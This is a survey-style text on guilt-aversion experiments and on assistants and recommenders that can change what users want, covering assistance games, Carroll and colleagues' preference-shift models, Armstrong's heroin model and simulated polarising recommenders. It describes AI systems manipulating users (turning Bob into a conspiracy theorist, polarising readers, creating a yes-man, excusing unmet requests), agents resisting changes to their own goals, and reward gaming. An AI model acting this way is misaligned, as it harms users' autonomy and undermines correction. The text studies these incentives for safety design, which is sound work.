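In *Testing Guilt Aversion*, Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2007) dealt with the problem by showing each giver what the recipient had guessed. They began with a dictator game, in which one person divides a sum and the other has to accept the result. Recipients guessed the average gift without knowing that givers would see their guesses, so they had no reason to exaggerate. Across 84 pairs, the correlation between guess and gift was −0.075, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Two trust games, one of them almost identical to the game with the die, gave correlations of 0.085 and −0.071.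 The researchers concluded that guilt aversion had little effect in their experiments and that earlier findings may have come from people projecting their own intentions onto others.

Later experiments suggest that the average hid opposite reactions. Khalmetski, Ockenfels and Werner (2015), in *Surprising Gifts*, asked 191 dictators to state a gift for each expectation their recipient might have. The overall correlation was again near zero (−0.017), but 54% of the dictators responded systematically to expectations. About 70% of these gave more as expectations rose, and the rest gave less. The researchers explain the second group by a taste for giving pleasant surprises, since a low expectation leaves more room to exceed it. They also found evidence of projection, as dictators' guesses about what recipients expected correlated with their own gifts at 0.44.

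A giver who likes to surprise people benefits when the recipient expects little, but also gives more in that case, so lowering a recipient's expectations does not always lead to a smaller gift. The guilt formula does not account for this possibility.

In *The limits of guilt*, Balafoutas and Fornwagner (2017) found a different pattern among 108 dictators who each divided €16. The average gift rose with the recipient's expectation until the recipient expected half the money (€8), and then fell. Even at its peak, the average gift was only €3.75. About 18% of dictators gave steadily more as expectations rose, 20% gave steadily less, and another 20% gave more up to some point and less beyond it. The researchers think that people resent expectations they consider excessive. They point out that a taste for surprising others cannot explain the dictators whose gifts first rose and then fell.

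Heintz, Celse and colleagues (2015), in *Facing expectations*, also found that expectations mattered only up to half the money. Expectations above half had no more measurable effect than the last digit of the recipient's identity card, which served as a control. The researchers argue that people respond to others' reasonable hopes about their behaviour, and that the guesses in Ellingsen and colleagues' dictator game, which concerned the average gift, did not express such hopes.

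Ignoring excessive expectations protects the giver from recipients who inflate them for gain. An agent that followed the formula exactly, with θ above 1, would give all 10 units to anyone who expected 10. Ellingsen and colleagues hid their plan from recipients because they feared such exaggeration.

Researchers also disagree about why people keep promises. Heintz and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment by Vanberg in which some participants made a promise and were then paired with a new partner, who had received a promise from someone else. The new partners expected just as much as the original ones, but participants were much less likely to treat them generously. Vanberg concluded that people keep promises because they gave their word, not to avoid disappointing anyone.

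In *Promises and expectations*, Ederer and Stremitzer (2017) kept the original pairs together and varied the expectation instead. After the dictator had sent a message, a random device determined whether the dictator could share anything. Both players knew whether the chance was five in six or one in six, but only the dictator learned the result. Among dictators who had promised and were able to share, the average gift was $7.08 when the chance had been five in six and $6.48 when it had been one in six. Among those who had made no promise, the difference was not statistically significant. The recipient's expectation therefore had its own effect after a promise, but it raised the average gift by only about 60 cents. Dictators who promised gave $2.16 more than those who did not, though this partly reflects what kind of person makes promises.

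Fairness can also outweigh guilt, as Stringhi (2026) found in another trust game. In the basic version, if A trusted B, B could either share, giving each €8, or take €11 and leave A with nothing. A second version doubled A's payoffs, so sharing gave A €16 and B €8. Guilt aversion predicts more sharing in the second version because A has more to lose, while inequity aversion predicts less because sharing now leaves B with less than A. Sharing fell from 44% to 20%.

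Guilt does not explain the drop. Bs in the second version also thought that As were less confident that Bs would share, which by itself would reduce guilt. But the expected payoff a selfish B would take away had not fallen. By the Bs' average guesses, an A who trusted them could expect about €2.80 in the basic version (a 35% chance of €8) and €3.20 in the second (a 20% chance of €16).

### Paying to keep the recipient uninformed

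In all these experiments, givers could not avoid the recipient's expectations. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, gave them a way to do so. Forty dictators first decided how to divide $10. Before the recipients heard about the game, each dictator could choose to take $9 and leave, in which case the recipient would get nothing and never know there had been anything to share.

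Eleven of the 40 took the $9. Someone who cares only about money, whether their own or the recipient's, would have no reason to do this, because they could have kept the whole $10, or kept $9 and given the recipient $1. Nine of the eleven had planned to share, and the planned gifts of the whole group averaged about $2.70.

The guilt formula accounts for both types of dictator who left. With θ = 1.5 and an expected gift of $5, staying is worth at most 5, so leaving with $9 is much better. With θ = 0.5, a dictator who stays and keeps everything gets 10 − 2.5 = 7.5, still less than the 9 from leaving. This could explain why two dictators who had planned to give nothing still paid a dollar to avoid the recipient's expectations.

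In a second study, Dana and colleagues added a version in which recipients never learned of the game even if the dictator stayed. Any gift arrived as part of their payment for another task. Only one dictator paid to leave this version, so those who paid to leave the other version were evidently paying to keep the recipient from learning of the game. But most dictators in the first study stayed, and many of them shared, so the result does not show that all giving comes from a fear of disappointing people.

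Other experiments point the same way. Heintz and colleagues describe a field study at a Las Vegas bus station, where people who did not know they were in an experiment received money. They could share it with a stranger who was unaware of the money, but none of the 30 gave anything. In *Do I Care if You Know I Betrayed You?*, Li and Cox report that more people betray a partner's trust when the partner cannot discover the betrayal, even though the payoffs are identical. This is closer to guilt from blame, because only the partner's knowledge differs.

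Talking can serve the same purpose as leaving. In a 2011 experiment by Andreoni and Rao, dictators who could send an explanation with their gift gave much less than those who could not. Heintz and colleagues think these dictators used the explanation to persuade recipients to expect little. Writing an excuse may instead have eased the dictators' consciences without changing what anyone expected.

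### Honest warnings and lowered hopes

Lowering someone's expectations is often right. A builder who cannot start until May should say so, because the customer can then hire someone else. The guilt formula rewards this warning the same as an excuse, since both reduce the expectation e.

The trust game with the die shows why timing matters. Suppose B does not intend to roll. If B says so before A chooses, A can opt out and take $5 instead of ending up with nothing. But if A opts out, B also gets $5 and loses the chance of $14.

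Now suppose that B says nothing until A has stayed in. A is certain that B will roll, and so expects $10 on average. With θ = 1.5, rolling is worth 10 to B, and refusing is worth 14 − 1.5 × 10 = −1, so B rolls. But if B can now persuade A to expect nothing, and the penalty is based on this new expectation, refusing is worth 14, so B refuses. The message comes too late for A to opt out, and it costs A the $10 that B would otherwise have provided on average.

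A designer could avoid this by measuring the shortfall against what the other party expected when it committed itself. B would still be rewarded for the early warning, because A would hear it before choosing, but not for the late one. The common law also takes reliance into account. Ederer and Stremitzer explain that, under the doctrine of promissory estoppel, someone who suffers a loss by relying on an expectation can base a claim on that reliance only if the other party's promise induced it.

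An early message can still be an excuse. In the ten-unit example, the agent persuades the other party to expect 1, and its warning comes true only because the other party believes it. An agent with θ = 1.5 would have given 5 to someone who still expected 5. The builder, by contrast, is busy until May whatever the customer believes. An assistant that talks a user out of a request it could have met is like the agent in the example. To tell an excuse from a genuine warning, an observer needs to know what the agent would have done if the other party had not believed the message.

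## Goal gaps: assistants whose users' preferences can change

If an assistant talks someone out of a request, the person may not only expect less but also stop wanting the thing at all. This closes the goal gap, the distance between what the assistant does and what its user wants, without the assistant doing anything useful. Most mathematical work on AI assistance leaves out this possibility because it treats the user's preferences as fixed before the assistant acts.

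### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a person and an assistant share one reward, but at the start only the person knows what earns it. Fern and colleagues (2014) and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) introduced the idea, the latter under the name "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". The game opens with a random draw of a starting state and of a parameter θ, which encodes the person's goal. At each step both players act, both receive the same reward, and the world moves to a new state. The person knows θ. The assistant sees only the world and what the two of them have done so far, and has to work out θ from that. Together they try to maximise the expected value of

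Σ γ^(t−1) · R(sₜ, aₜ, a′ₜ; θ)

where sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ is the person's action, a′ₜ is the assistant's, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

θ has no time index, so the person wants the same thing at the last step as at the first, whatever the assistant does. In a causal influence diagram, no arrow would run from the assistant's decisions to θ, so the assistant has no control incentive over it. The assistant can change only its own estimate of θ. A better estimate lets it help more, which gives it a reason to ask questions or to wait and see what the person does next. The reward also depends on θ itself and not on the person's feedback, so the assistant gains nothing by hiding its mistakes.

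Early work solved only small versions of this game, with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a much larger version based on the block-building game Minecraft. A player works towards a house that the assistant can't see, one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The shared reward is the fall in edit distance, the smallest number of blocks someone would have to place or break to turn the current structure into the goal. A correct block earns +1 and a wrong one earns −1.

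A standard reinforcement learning method learned to build almost nothing, because early in training most of its blocks were wrong. The researchers' own method plans using predictions of the player's actions and the rewards. A simulated player finished 70.8% of the house with 200 actions when working alone, and 79.8% with 158 actions when working with the assistant. Real players also needed fewer actions with the assistant's help, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. In one case the assistant had built the walls too tall, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant broke the others.

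This is a gap reward with one end fixed. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, so the most the players can earn is the starting distance, which they get only by finishing the house.

Suppose the assistant could change which house the player wants. Its incentive would depend on how the designer measured progress. One way is to reward each step by the distance to the old goal before the step minus the distance to the new goal after it. If the player had 100 blocks left to place, the assistant could then earn 100 points at once by persuading them that the house was already finished. If both distances were instead measured to the player's present goal, that persuasion would earn nothing. But the assistant could place a block, talk the player out of wanting it, remove it, talk the player back into wanting it and place it again, earning a point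 for every placement and removal with no upper limit. With a fixed goal, the two ways of measuring give identical rewards.

A newer model allows preferences to vary, but the assistant still cannot influence them. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game of T rounds in which the person's preference can differ from round to round. The person sees the round's preference and acts, the assistant sees only that action and responds, and both receive the same reward. The whole sequence of preferences is fixed before the first round, an assumption the researchers call "oblivious".

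They then measure success against the best pair of policies in hindsight, one for each player. Their learning methods earn at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what that pair would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger fraction unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false.

The comparison in hindsight relies on a fixed sequence of preferences because it measures how another pair of policies would have done with the same preferences. If preferences responded to play, another pair would have faced different ones. The researchers call this the "adaptive" setting, where an adversary may choose each preference after seeing the earlier rounds, and prove that learning to assist well there has fundamental limits. The guarantee also excludes real users whose preferences depend on what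 the assistant did earlier, even though they are not adversaries.

### When the assistant's actions change the preferences

Carroll and colleagues drop the assumption of fixed preferences. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts:

⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of states of the outside world, and A is the set of the system's actions. Θ is the set of the person's possible "cognitive states", which include preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how the person judges events. The transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the joint probability of the next world state and the next cognitive state. R_θ is a family of reward functions, one for each cognitive state, so the same event can get a high reward under one θ and a low reward under another.

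This formalism doesn't say which θ should do the scoring. One natural choice is the person's cognitive state at the time:

R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … up to the horizon H

This is real-time reward. A recommender trained to maximise total clicks uses something close to it, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem with Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially dislikes conspiracy theories, so he rates being shown them at −100 and the system doing nothing at +10. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates being shown more at +100 and the system doing nothing at −100. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his original preferences.

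The first act of influence scores −100 because Bob judges it before it has changed him. Each later act scores +100. Over H steps, constant influence earns −100 + 100(H − 1), while doing nothing earns 10H.

| Horizon H | Always do nothing | Always influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 9,800 |

At any horizon above two, the best policy under real-time reward is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one. If Bob objected more strongly, influencing him would still become the best policy, but at a longer horizon. If he scored the first act of influence at −1,000, for example, that horizon would be 13.

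Bob could try to protect himself by objecting more strongly when the horizon is longer. Carroll and colleagues reply that the influenced Bob could then exaggerate in the same way, so the original Bob would have to keep raising his score indefinitely.

An assistant can change a person's preferences without persuading them. In another of their examples, a robot and a person cook soup together in a kitchen based on the video game Overcooked. Each soup needs three onions and one plate. The person gets points for the team's score, plus θ points for each onion they deliver and 1 − θ for each plate. Doing a task makes the person enjoy it more, so delivering an onion moves θ halfway to 1 and delivering a plate halves θ. A person who starts at θ = 0 enjoys only plates, but delivering three onions in a row raises θ to 0.875. Because each soup needs more onions than plates, a person who likes onions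 can score up to 2 points more per soup. A robot that maximises real-time reward can therefore gain by blocking the plates until the person gives up and fetches onions.

The formalism also defines an incentive for influence, more broadly than the causal diagrams do. An objective creates this incentive if every best policy makes the person change differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. Influence that is only a side effect therefore counts, though it is not a control incentive. Kanwal and Tran argue that the right comparison depends on the setting, and that in education it might be a human tutor instead of no system.

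### Why a long enough horizon favours influence

Carroll and colleagues prove a general result about real-time reward in a simple class of these processes. The person has two possible cognitive states, θ₀ at the start and θ₁ after influence. Nothing happens by chance, one particular action brings about the change, and the change is permanent. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average reward per step that a policy π earns in the long run, starting from world state s and cognitive state θ. Suppose that some policy π satisfies

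r̄(π, s′, θ₁) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε

where s₀ is the starting state of the world, s′ is its state just after the influence, ε is a positive number, and the maximum is over all policies π₀ that never use the influence action. Then for every sufficiently long horizon, every optimal policy influences the person. In words, if the system can earn a higher long-run average from the changed person than it could ever earn from the unchanged one, a long enough horizon makes changing the person worthwhile.

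The proof compares policies that never influence the person with one that goes straight to the influence action and then follows π. Reaching that action takes a fixed number of steps, so any loss from getting there is limited, and the continuing gain of more than ε per step eventually exceeds it. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, because he recovers when the system stops, but the same reasoning explains the table, where influence averages nearly 100 a step in the long run and doing nothing averages 10.

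The theorem doesn't limit how bad the change can be by the person's original standards. It also doesn't specify how many steps are enough. The number could be three, or it could be more than any system plans for.

### Why a short horizon is not enough

The obvious response, keeping the horizon short, removes some influence. A system that looks only one step ahead would leave Bob alone. It also can't learn a strategy that takes ten steps, whether to wear down a user's resistance or to teach them something difficult.

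A short horizon isn't enough. With a horizon of one, Carroll and colleagues' recommender chooses clickbait over ordinary news because it doesn't count the later loss of trust. A longer horizon makes news the better choice.

How the longer horizon ends also matters. If the interaction stops at a known time, the best policy under real-time reward is to show news until the last step and then switch to clickbait, because there are no later steps in which clickbait could lower the reward. If the recommender instead looks a fixed number of steps ahead and replans at each step, a horizon of two or more is enough for it to choose news every time.

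Some influence is optimal only at intermediate horizons. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which doing nothing earns a reward of 1 per step. Influence earns −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, with the reward falling by 1 each step after that and eventually turning negative. At a horizon of 5, influence totals 4 and doing nothing totals 5. Influence has the higher total at horizons from 6 (10 against 6) to 15. At 16 it totals 15 against 16, and it remains lower at every longer horizon. In a more contrived case, influence is optimal at every odd horizon and at no even one.

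Designers therefore can't assume that a horizon that removes one kind of influence also removes the others. The researchers describe a hypothetical recommender whose designers lengthen its horizon to get rid of clickbait, which lets it learn to increase its reward by getting users addicted. They say it is an open empirical question whether deployed recommenders learn such long-term strategies.

It can also be hard to tell how long a system's horizon is. Suppose a recommender always picks the video that it predicts will lead to the most watch time over the whole session. It appears to look one step ahead because it picks one video at a time, but its prediction includes everything the user will watch afterwards, which depends on its later recommendations. If its operators keep retraining the predictor on data from the latest version of the recommender, they repeat the two steps of a standard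 reinforcement learning algorithm, estimating how well the current policy does and then improving it. Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions are accurate enough, this process ends at the best long-horizon policy. The effective horizon is then the length of the session, even though no one set it.

### The heroin model

The assistance game seemed to avoid this problem by keeping θ, the person's preferences, fixed. *Heroin model*, a post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, describes an assistant that also treats the person's preferences as fixed but ends up acting as if it were changing them.

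The assistant can either force heroin on a person or not. The person then responds in one of five ways, from strongly seeking heroin to strongly avoiding it. The person will desperately seek more heroin if the assistant forces it on them, and will moderately avoid it otherwise.

The assistant doesn't know what the person wants, so it considers a range of possible utility functions. In five simple ones, the person likes or dislikes heroin to some fixed degree. In twenty compound ones, the person's attitude depends on whether the assistant has forced heroin on them. For example, U(++, −) describes someone who strongly prefers heroin if it is forced on them and mildly prefers to avoid it otherwise. The assistant also assumes the person is rational, so that their behaviour always reveals what they want.

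The assistant starts with sensible beliefs, giving a probability of 0.45 to a strong dislike of heroin and 0.45 to a mild one. On the post's scale, a strong preference is worth 2 points and a mild one 1, so these two possibilities together contribute about −1.35 to the expected utility of forcing heroin on the user and +1.35 to that of refraining. The remaining possibilities are too unlikely to reverse the ranking, so the assistant refrains.

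Then the assistant learns that people seek heroin after being forced to take it and avoid it otherwise. If the person is rational, only U(++, −) fits this behavior. Under that function, the assistant forces heroin on the person because doing so scores higher. Forcing it scores 2, since the person gets something they strongly prefer, while not forcing it scores 1, since the person avoids something they mildly dislike.

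Under the assistant's own model, it has respected a preference that the person had all along. A better model would treat heroin as overwriting what the person wants, and under that model the assistant has replaced a weak preference with a strong one that it can easily satisfy. Learning more about people made the assistant behave worse in this case, and watching the person more closely doesn't correct the mistake, because both models predict the same behaviour. A sufficiently complicated utility function can make any behaviour look rational.

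A fixed θ removes the reason to alter preferences only if the assistant also correctly models how preferences lead to behaviour. If that model is wrong, the assistant may attribute the effects of its own actions to θ, as if the person had always wanted them. Laidlaw and colleagues also stress that an assistant needs an accurate model of people, though their concern is that it might misunderstand what people are trying to communicate. A Minecraft player is unlikely to break a block because the assistant has changed what they want, but that kind of influence is harder to rule out when the assistant holds long conversations.

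Readers offered less alarming versions of the model. In one, the assistant gives someone a sock and the person then looks for another. The formal structure is the same, but nothing has gone wrong. Another reader imagined a drug that does nothing except cure its own withdrawal symptoms. It would be rational to avoid the drug at first and seek it once addicted, so the compound function would be the right description in that case. We can't tell these cases apart from behaviour alone. We also need assumptions about which changes count as damage.

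### How much depends on the scale

The longest exchange in the comments on *Heroin model* concerns the numbers. One commenter pointed out that the assistant cannot tell these two utility functions apart:

- if heroin is forced, U₁; otherwise U₂
- if heroin is forced, U₁ − 1000; otherwise U₂

The person never chooses whether the assistant forces heroin, so subtracting 1,000 from the score of everything that might happen after it does so changes none of the person's choices. It does change the assistant's choice, because forcing heroin now scores −998 instead of 2, while refraining still scores 1. The person's behaviour is equally consistent with both functions, so what the assistant does depends on assumptions that its designer may never have examined.

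Armstrong agreed that comparing utilities requires a common scale, and replied that the model could use how hard the person pursues heroin as evidence of how rewarding it is. The commenter asked why strong pursuit should show that having heroin is very good rather than that being without it is very bad, and Armstrong conceded the point.

The commenter also proposed a way to find the scale. Suppose some other event always accompanies the forced heroin, and the person can help cause or prevent that event. We could tell which situation they prefer from what they try to do. If they did neither, we would naturally conclude that both situations are equally good, and the assistant would have no reason to favour one. This works for someone who understands both situations, but Bob, who now tries to avoid conspiracy theories, would seek them out once the system had changed him.

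Real-time reward has the same weakness. Subtracting 100 from every score Bob gives after being influenced makes more conspiracy material worth 0 and doing nothing worth −200. He still prefers the material by 200 points, but constant influence now earns −100 in total at any horizon, so the system does better by leaving him alone.

Carroll and colleagues give a sharper example, in which the person never wants to be influenced. In the original state, doing nothing scores 5 and influence scores 0. In the influenced state, doing nothing scores 25 and influence scores 20. The person prefers doing nothing by 5 points in both states, but the policy that maximises real-time reward chooses influence at every step except the last, because scores are much higher in the influenced state. Over ten steps, that policy earns 185 and doing nothing earns 50. If the influenced scores were all 20 points lower,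 the incentive would disappear. The researchers take this as a reason to doubt real-time reward, which assumes that points awarded by different versions of a person are comparable.

The objection defeats the claim that any assistant which cares about preferences will try to make them easier to satisfy. It has less force against a system whose reward already has a scale. A recommender trained on clicks gets the same reward for a click whether or not the user's preferences have changed. Clicks may be a poor measure of what users got, but they give the system a definite incentive to change users so that they click more.

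The incentive to reduce what a person wants comes from the gap reward's scale, which penalises unmet wants but not the loss of a want. In a simplified version of the ten-hour example that ignores effort, a person wants w hours of help and the assistant supplies x hours, where x is no more than w. The gap reward is −(w − x). Adding w to it gives a reward of x, the hours supplied. As long as w is fixed, the two rewards differ by a constant and lead to the same behaviour. If the assistant can change w and x stays the same, each hour it removes from w raises the gap reward by one point but leaves the second reward unchanged.

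Armstrong had considered using this sensitivity to scale as a test. If the assistant can't affect what people want, many different ways of scaling their possible utilities lead to the same behaviour. But if it can, each scaling may lead it to turn people into fanatics for a different cause, whichever is easiest to score highly on under that scaling. So a designer could change the scale slightly and check whether people end up with different values, which would mean the assistant is choosing their values for them.

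Armstrong then found a case that this test misses. Instead of a fanatic, the assistant could create a yes-man who agrees to whatever it proposes. This is useful on many different scales, since the assistant can then propose whichever goal scores best. Changing the scale makes little difference to what the person becomes, so the test detects no problem. The objection also weakens this part of the original claim least. It is hard to predict which particular want an assistant would instil without knowing the scale, but a general readiness to agree would often help.

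The commenter also objected to the phrase "easier to satisfy". An addict might demand twice as much heroin as the assistant can provide, which would make them harder to satisfy than before, but still pursue heroin strongly enough for the model to record a high reward. Someone who is truly easy to satisfy would want something that is already true, such as for the speed of light to be above 100 metres per second. Armstrong thought that the assistant would eventually make its user that easy to satisfy, for instance by offering an addict more heroin in return for naming whatever reward function suited the assistant. The commenter expected a precise version of that argument to fail for the same reason as the first argument.

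A gap reward can even lead a system to make someone want more. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one unit less than he wants to. The system can make him so anxious about dehydration that he wants three, and he then drinks two. This closes the gap measured by his original want, but he is still one unit short of his new one, and the anxiety makes him much worse off, at −5 instead of −1. Under real-time reward, the system leaves him alone. Scoring by the original want removed the incentive to influence the person in the ten-hour example, but it creates one here because what people want also affects what they do for themselves.

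*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) proposed an early test for gains that exist only because values have changed. It compares how a future scores by the values people held just before an action with how it scores by the values they hold afterwards. Its strictest condition rules out an action if any later increase in score is due to the change in values. For Bob, a future full of conspiracy theories scores −100 per step by his values before the influence and +100 per step by his values after it, so the condition would rule out the first act of influence. But this comparison needs a common scale too. If the influenced Bob's scores were 200 points lower per step, the increase would vanish, though he would have changed just as much.

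### An agent penalised for differing from people's goals

In all these cases, the assistant compares what happens with what someone wants. A more literal goal gap would be the difference between the agent's goals and people's. An agent penalised for that difference could close the gap by changing its own goals or by changing people's.

Suppose an agent would keep a town's streetlights on for 0 hours a night, while the residents want 10. The agent can raise its own target by x hours and persuade the residents to lower theirs by d hours. If both changes take effort, the agent faces the same trade-off as in the ten-hour example, except that a now sets the effort of changing its own target and b the effort of changing the residents'. If changing the residents' target takes a hundred times as much effort as changing its own by the same amount (a = 1, b = 100), the agent moves 4.98 hours and the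 residents move 0.05. If the values of a and b are swapped, the residents move 4.98 hours and the agent moves 0.05. The remaining gap is 4.98 hours in both cases, so the penalty for disagreement is the same whether the agent mostly moved toward the residents' view or mostly persuaded them to move toward its own.

An agent's own goal may well be harder to change than its users' preferences. If the agent adopted a target of 10 hours, it would then keep the lights on for longer, which is bad by its current goal, so it has a reason to resist the change. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) addresses this resistance in a model where the agent's goal is part of the state of the world, so events can change it. The agent plans as though updates sent through designated channels would not change its goal, which removes its reason to block them. In the streetlight example, this would correspond to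 a low value of a. But the agent would still persuade the residents if b were also low.

A penalty on uncertainty can put similar pressure on people, even if it isn't defined in terms of their goals. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) describes an agent that manages the production of petrol cars and loses reward when its forecast of output is too uncertain. The penalty usefully encourages the agent to gather information and avoid risky investments, but it also rewards the agent for making the people around it more predictable. The paper compares this with road design, where signs and markings make drivers behave more predictably, but warns that an agent might go so far that it threatens people's freedom or dignity.

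In this design, people can revise the agent's reward through an input terminal, and the agent has no incentive to make their use of the terminal more predictable. If the pressure becomes too great, people can use the terminal to change the penalty, but this works only if they still mind the pressure by then.

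## Recommender systems that shift what users like

The system that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist was imaginary, but real recommender systems choose posts, videos and articles for billions of people. Social media companies rank this content largely by how much engagement they expect it to get, such as clicks, likes, comments and viewing time.

### Engagement as a gap reward

People tend to click on what they like, so engagement is high when what the system shows is close to what the user likes. A count of clicks doesn't record whether the system adapted to the user's tastes or changed them. Someone who clicks on nine cookery videos out of ten may have liked cookery all along, or may have come to like it after weeks of seeing little else.

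Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, express the same relationship as a formula, though for personal AI assistants instead of feeds. If V stands for the user's values and M for the assistant's model of them, the user turns to the assistant with probability

exp(−γ · ‖V − M‖²)

which falls as the distance between V and M grows, at a rate set by γ. At each step, M moves a fraction λ of the way towards V, and V moves a fraction α of the way towards M. Without the other influences in the model, such as friends and experience, the gap shrinks by the factor 1 − λ − α at each step, and the user covers α/(α + λ) of the distance. With λ = 0.3 and α = 0.1, the user moves a quarter of the way. If the two values are swapped, the user moves three quarters of the way, but use of the assistant rises just as fast. The researchers also describe "trust traps",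 in which user and assistant stay close to each other while both drift away from the values that would suit the user's circumstances. Use stays high throughout.

A system can also raise engagement without matching users better or changing them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models people who decide deliberately whether to start on an item, but impulsively how long to stay with it. Suppose someone at work wants calm music, but listens to it for only 10 minutes at a time and to a favourite singer, who distracts them, for 30. A system that maximises listening time will play the singer. Calm music brings more listening time only if the user refuses the singer more than two times in three. Shirali proves that only users who look far enough ahead will find this effort worthwhile.

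### From a recommendation to a later click

Kasirzadeh and Evans use an example of two students to explain why past clicks are not enough to predict the next one. Both students have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one because she is interested in politics and the other because his friends are in the pictures. The system has identical records of them, but she is more likely to click on an article about national politics. The next click therefore depends on a hidden variable, the user's actual preferences, which the researchers call θ. This θ can change in response to what the user sees, whereas the θ in an assistance game is fixed.

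A recommendation can earn a click immediately, as the designer intended, or change the user's hidden preferences, θ, and so affect later clicks. The second effect can give the system a control incentive over θ. The system can act on this incentive without representing θ, by learning which sequences of recommendations lead to more clicks.

The two researchers define user tampering at two levels:

- User tampering is *learnable* if the system can affect the user's later preferences and would earn a higher expected reward by doing so.
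- A system *exploits* user tampering if π(s) ≠ π′(s) in at least one state s, where π is its trained policy and π′ is the one it would have learned if recommendations could not change preferences.

Neither definition requires harm. If trust in a website counts as one of the user's opinions, a recommender that holds back clickbait to preserve that trust exploits user tampering just as much as one that makes people more extreme.

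### A simulated recommender that polarises its users

To test whether a system would learn to exploit user tampering, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that offers a user 30 articles, one at a time. Each article comes from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and the system earns 1 for every click. There are five users, who start with these probabilities of clicking:

| User | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
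|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, the simulation multiplies their probability of clicking on left-wing articles by a random "polarisation factor" that averages more than 1. Right-wing users react to left-wing articles in the same way. The researchers capped every probability at 0.75 because they thought it unrealistic for anyone to click on everything from their own side. The system has access only to how many articles it has shown from each source and how many of them the user has clicked on, not to these probabilities.

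The researchers trained the system with Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each action in each state. They chose the simple version because it provably converges on the best policy. The deep-learning version common in industry might have settled on a good policy without tampering, even if a better one existed. The simulation therefore shows which policy earns the most reward in this environment, but not how easily a commercial system would find it.

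After training, they ran 10,000 evaluation episodes with each user. With left-wing users, the system spent most of the first quarter of the episode showing centrist and left-wing articles, which let it identify the type of user. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half it showed mainly left-wing articles, which the users were now more likely to click on. With right-wing users, it did the reverse.

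The centrist was the exception, because the polarisation rule only strengthens a leaning that the user already has. The system could not change the centrist's preferences, so its recommendations closely followed what that user liked at the start. It had evidently learned which users it could influence, rather than pushing everyone in one direction. It also used the three phases on four users who were not in its training, including one who clicked on left-wing articles half the time and on anything else one time in twenty.

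These results depend on a polarisation rule that Kasirzadeh and Evans built into the simulated users. The simulation shows that a learner can find and use such an effect, but not that real people react this way. The researchers based the rule on evidence that exposure to opposing views can make people more extreme. However, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues note in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024) that field experiments that increased such exposure have found both increases and decreases in polarisation.

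Polarising users also earned the system little extra reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared it with a crude baseline that makes random recommendations for the first third of the episode, then recommends only the source with the most clicks per article. This baseline earned a similar total reward without systematically polarising anyone. Even so, the Q-learning system learned the polarising policy each time they retrained it.

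The baseline still benefits from some polarisation, because some of its random recommendations come from the opposing side. The following illustration shows how much this can matter, assuming a strong left user, a polarisation factor of exactly 1.2, and a system that already knows which side the user is on.

| Recommendations | Expected clicks if the user cannot change | Expected clicks if the user can change |
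|---|---|---|
| 30 left-wing | 12 | 12 |
| 10 random, then 20 left-wing | 10 | 15.9 |
| 4 right-wing, then 26 left-wing | 10.8 | 19.9 |

The best plan is to show only left-wing articles if the user cannot change, but to begin with four right-wing ones if the user can. The definition of exploitation is based on this difference. The plan that starts at random gains 5.9 clicks from unplanned polarisation. A simple recommender can therefore change its users, and gain clicks as a result, without having learned to do so.

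### Recommenders that change their own audience

Three years before this simulation, Krueger and colleagues had given the phenomenon a more general name, "auto-induced distributional shift", which means a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. Such a shift can be welcome, as when a collision alarm prevents collisions. Snow also changes the inputs of a crash predictor trained in summer, but that shift is not auto-induced because the predictor did not cause it.

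A recommender can change which people use the service, for example by driving away those whose clicks are hard to predict, or it can change what a given person clicks on. Krueger and colleagues simulated both effects with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each time the recommender showed a type of user an article in the top position, that type became more interested in the article's topic. Users also came back more often the more they liked the top article.

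The researchers trained 20 recommenders to predict clicks, with and without population-based training, the outer loop that replaces the worst learners with copies of the best. With the outer loop, predictions became accurate sooner, the audience and its interests changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. Within a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user. At equal accuracy, the outer loop caused less change than ordinary training below 60% accuracy and more above it. Recommenders seem to have needed to be fairly accurate before they could benefit from changing their audience.

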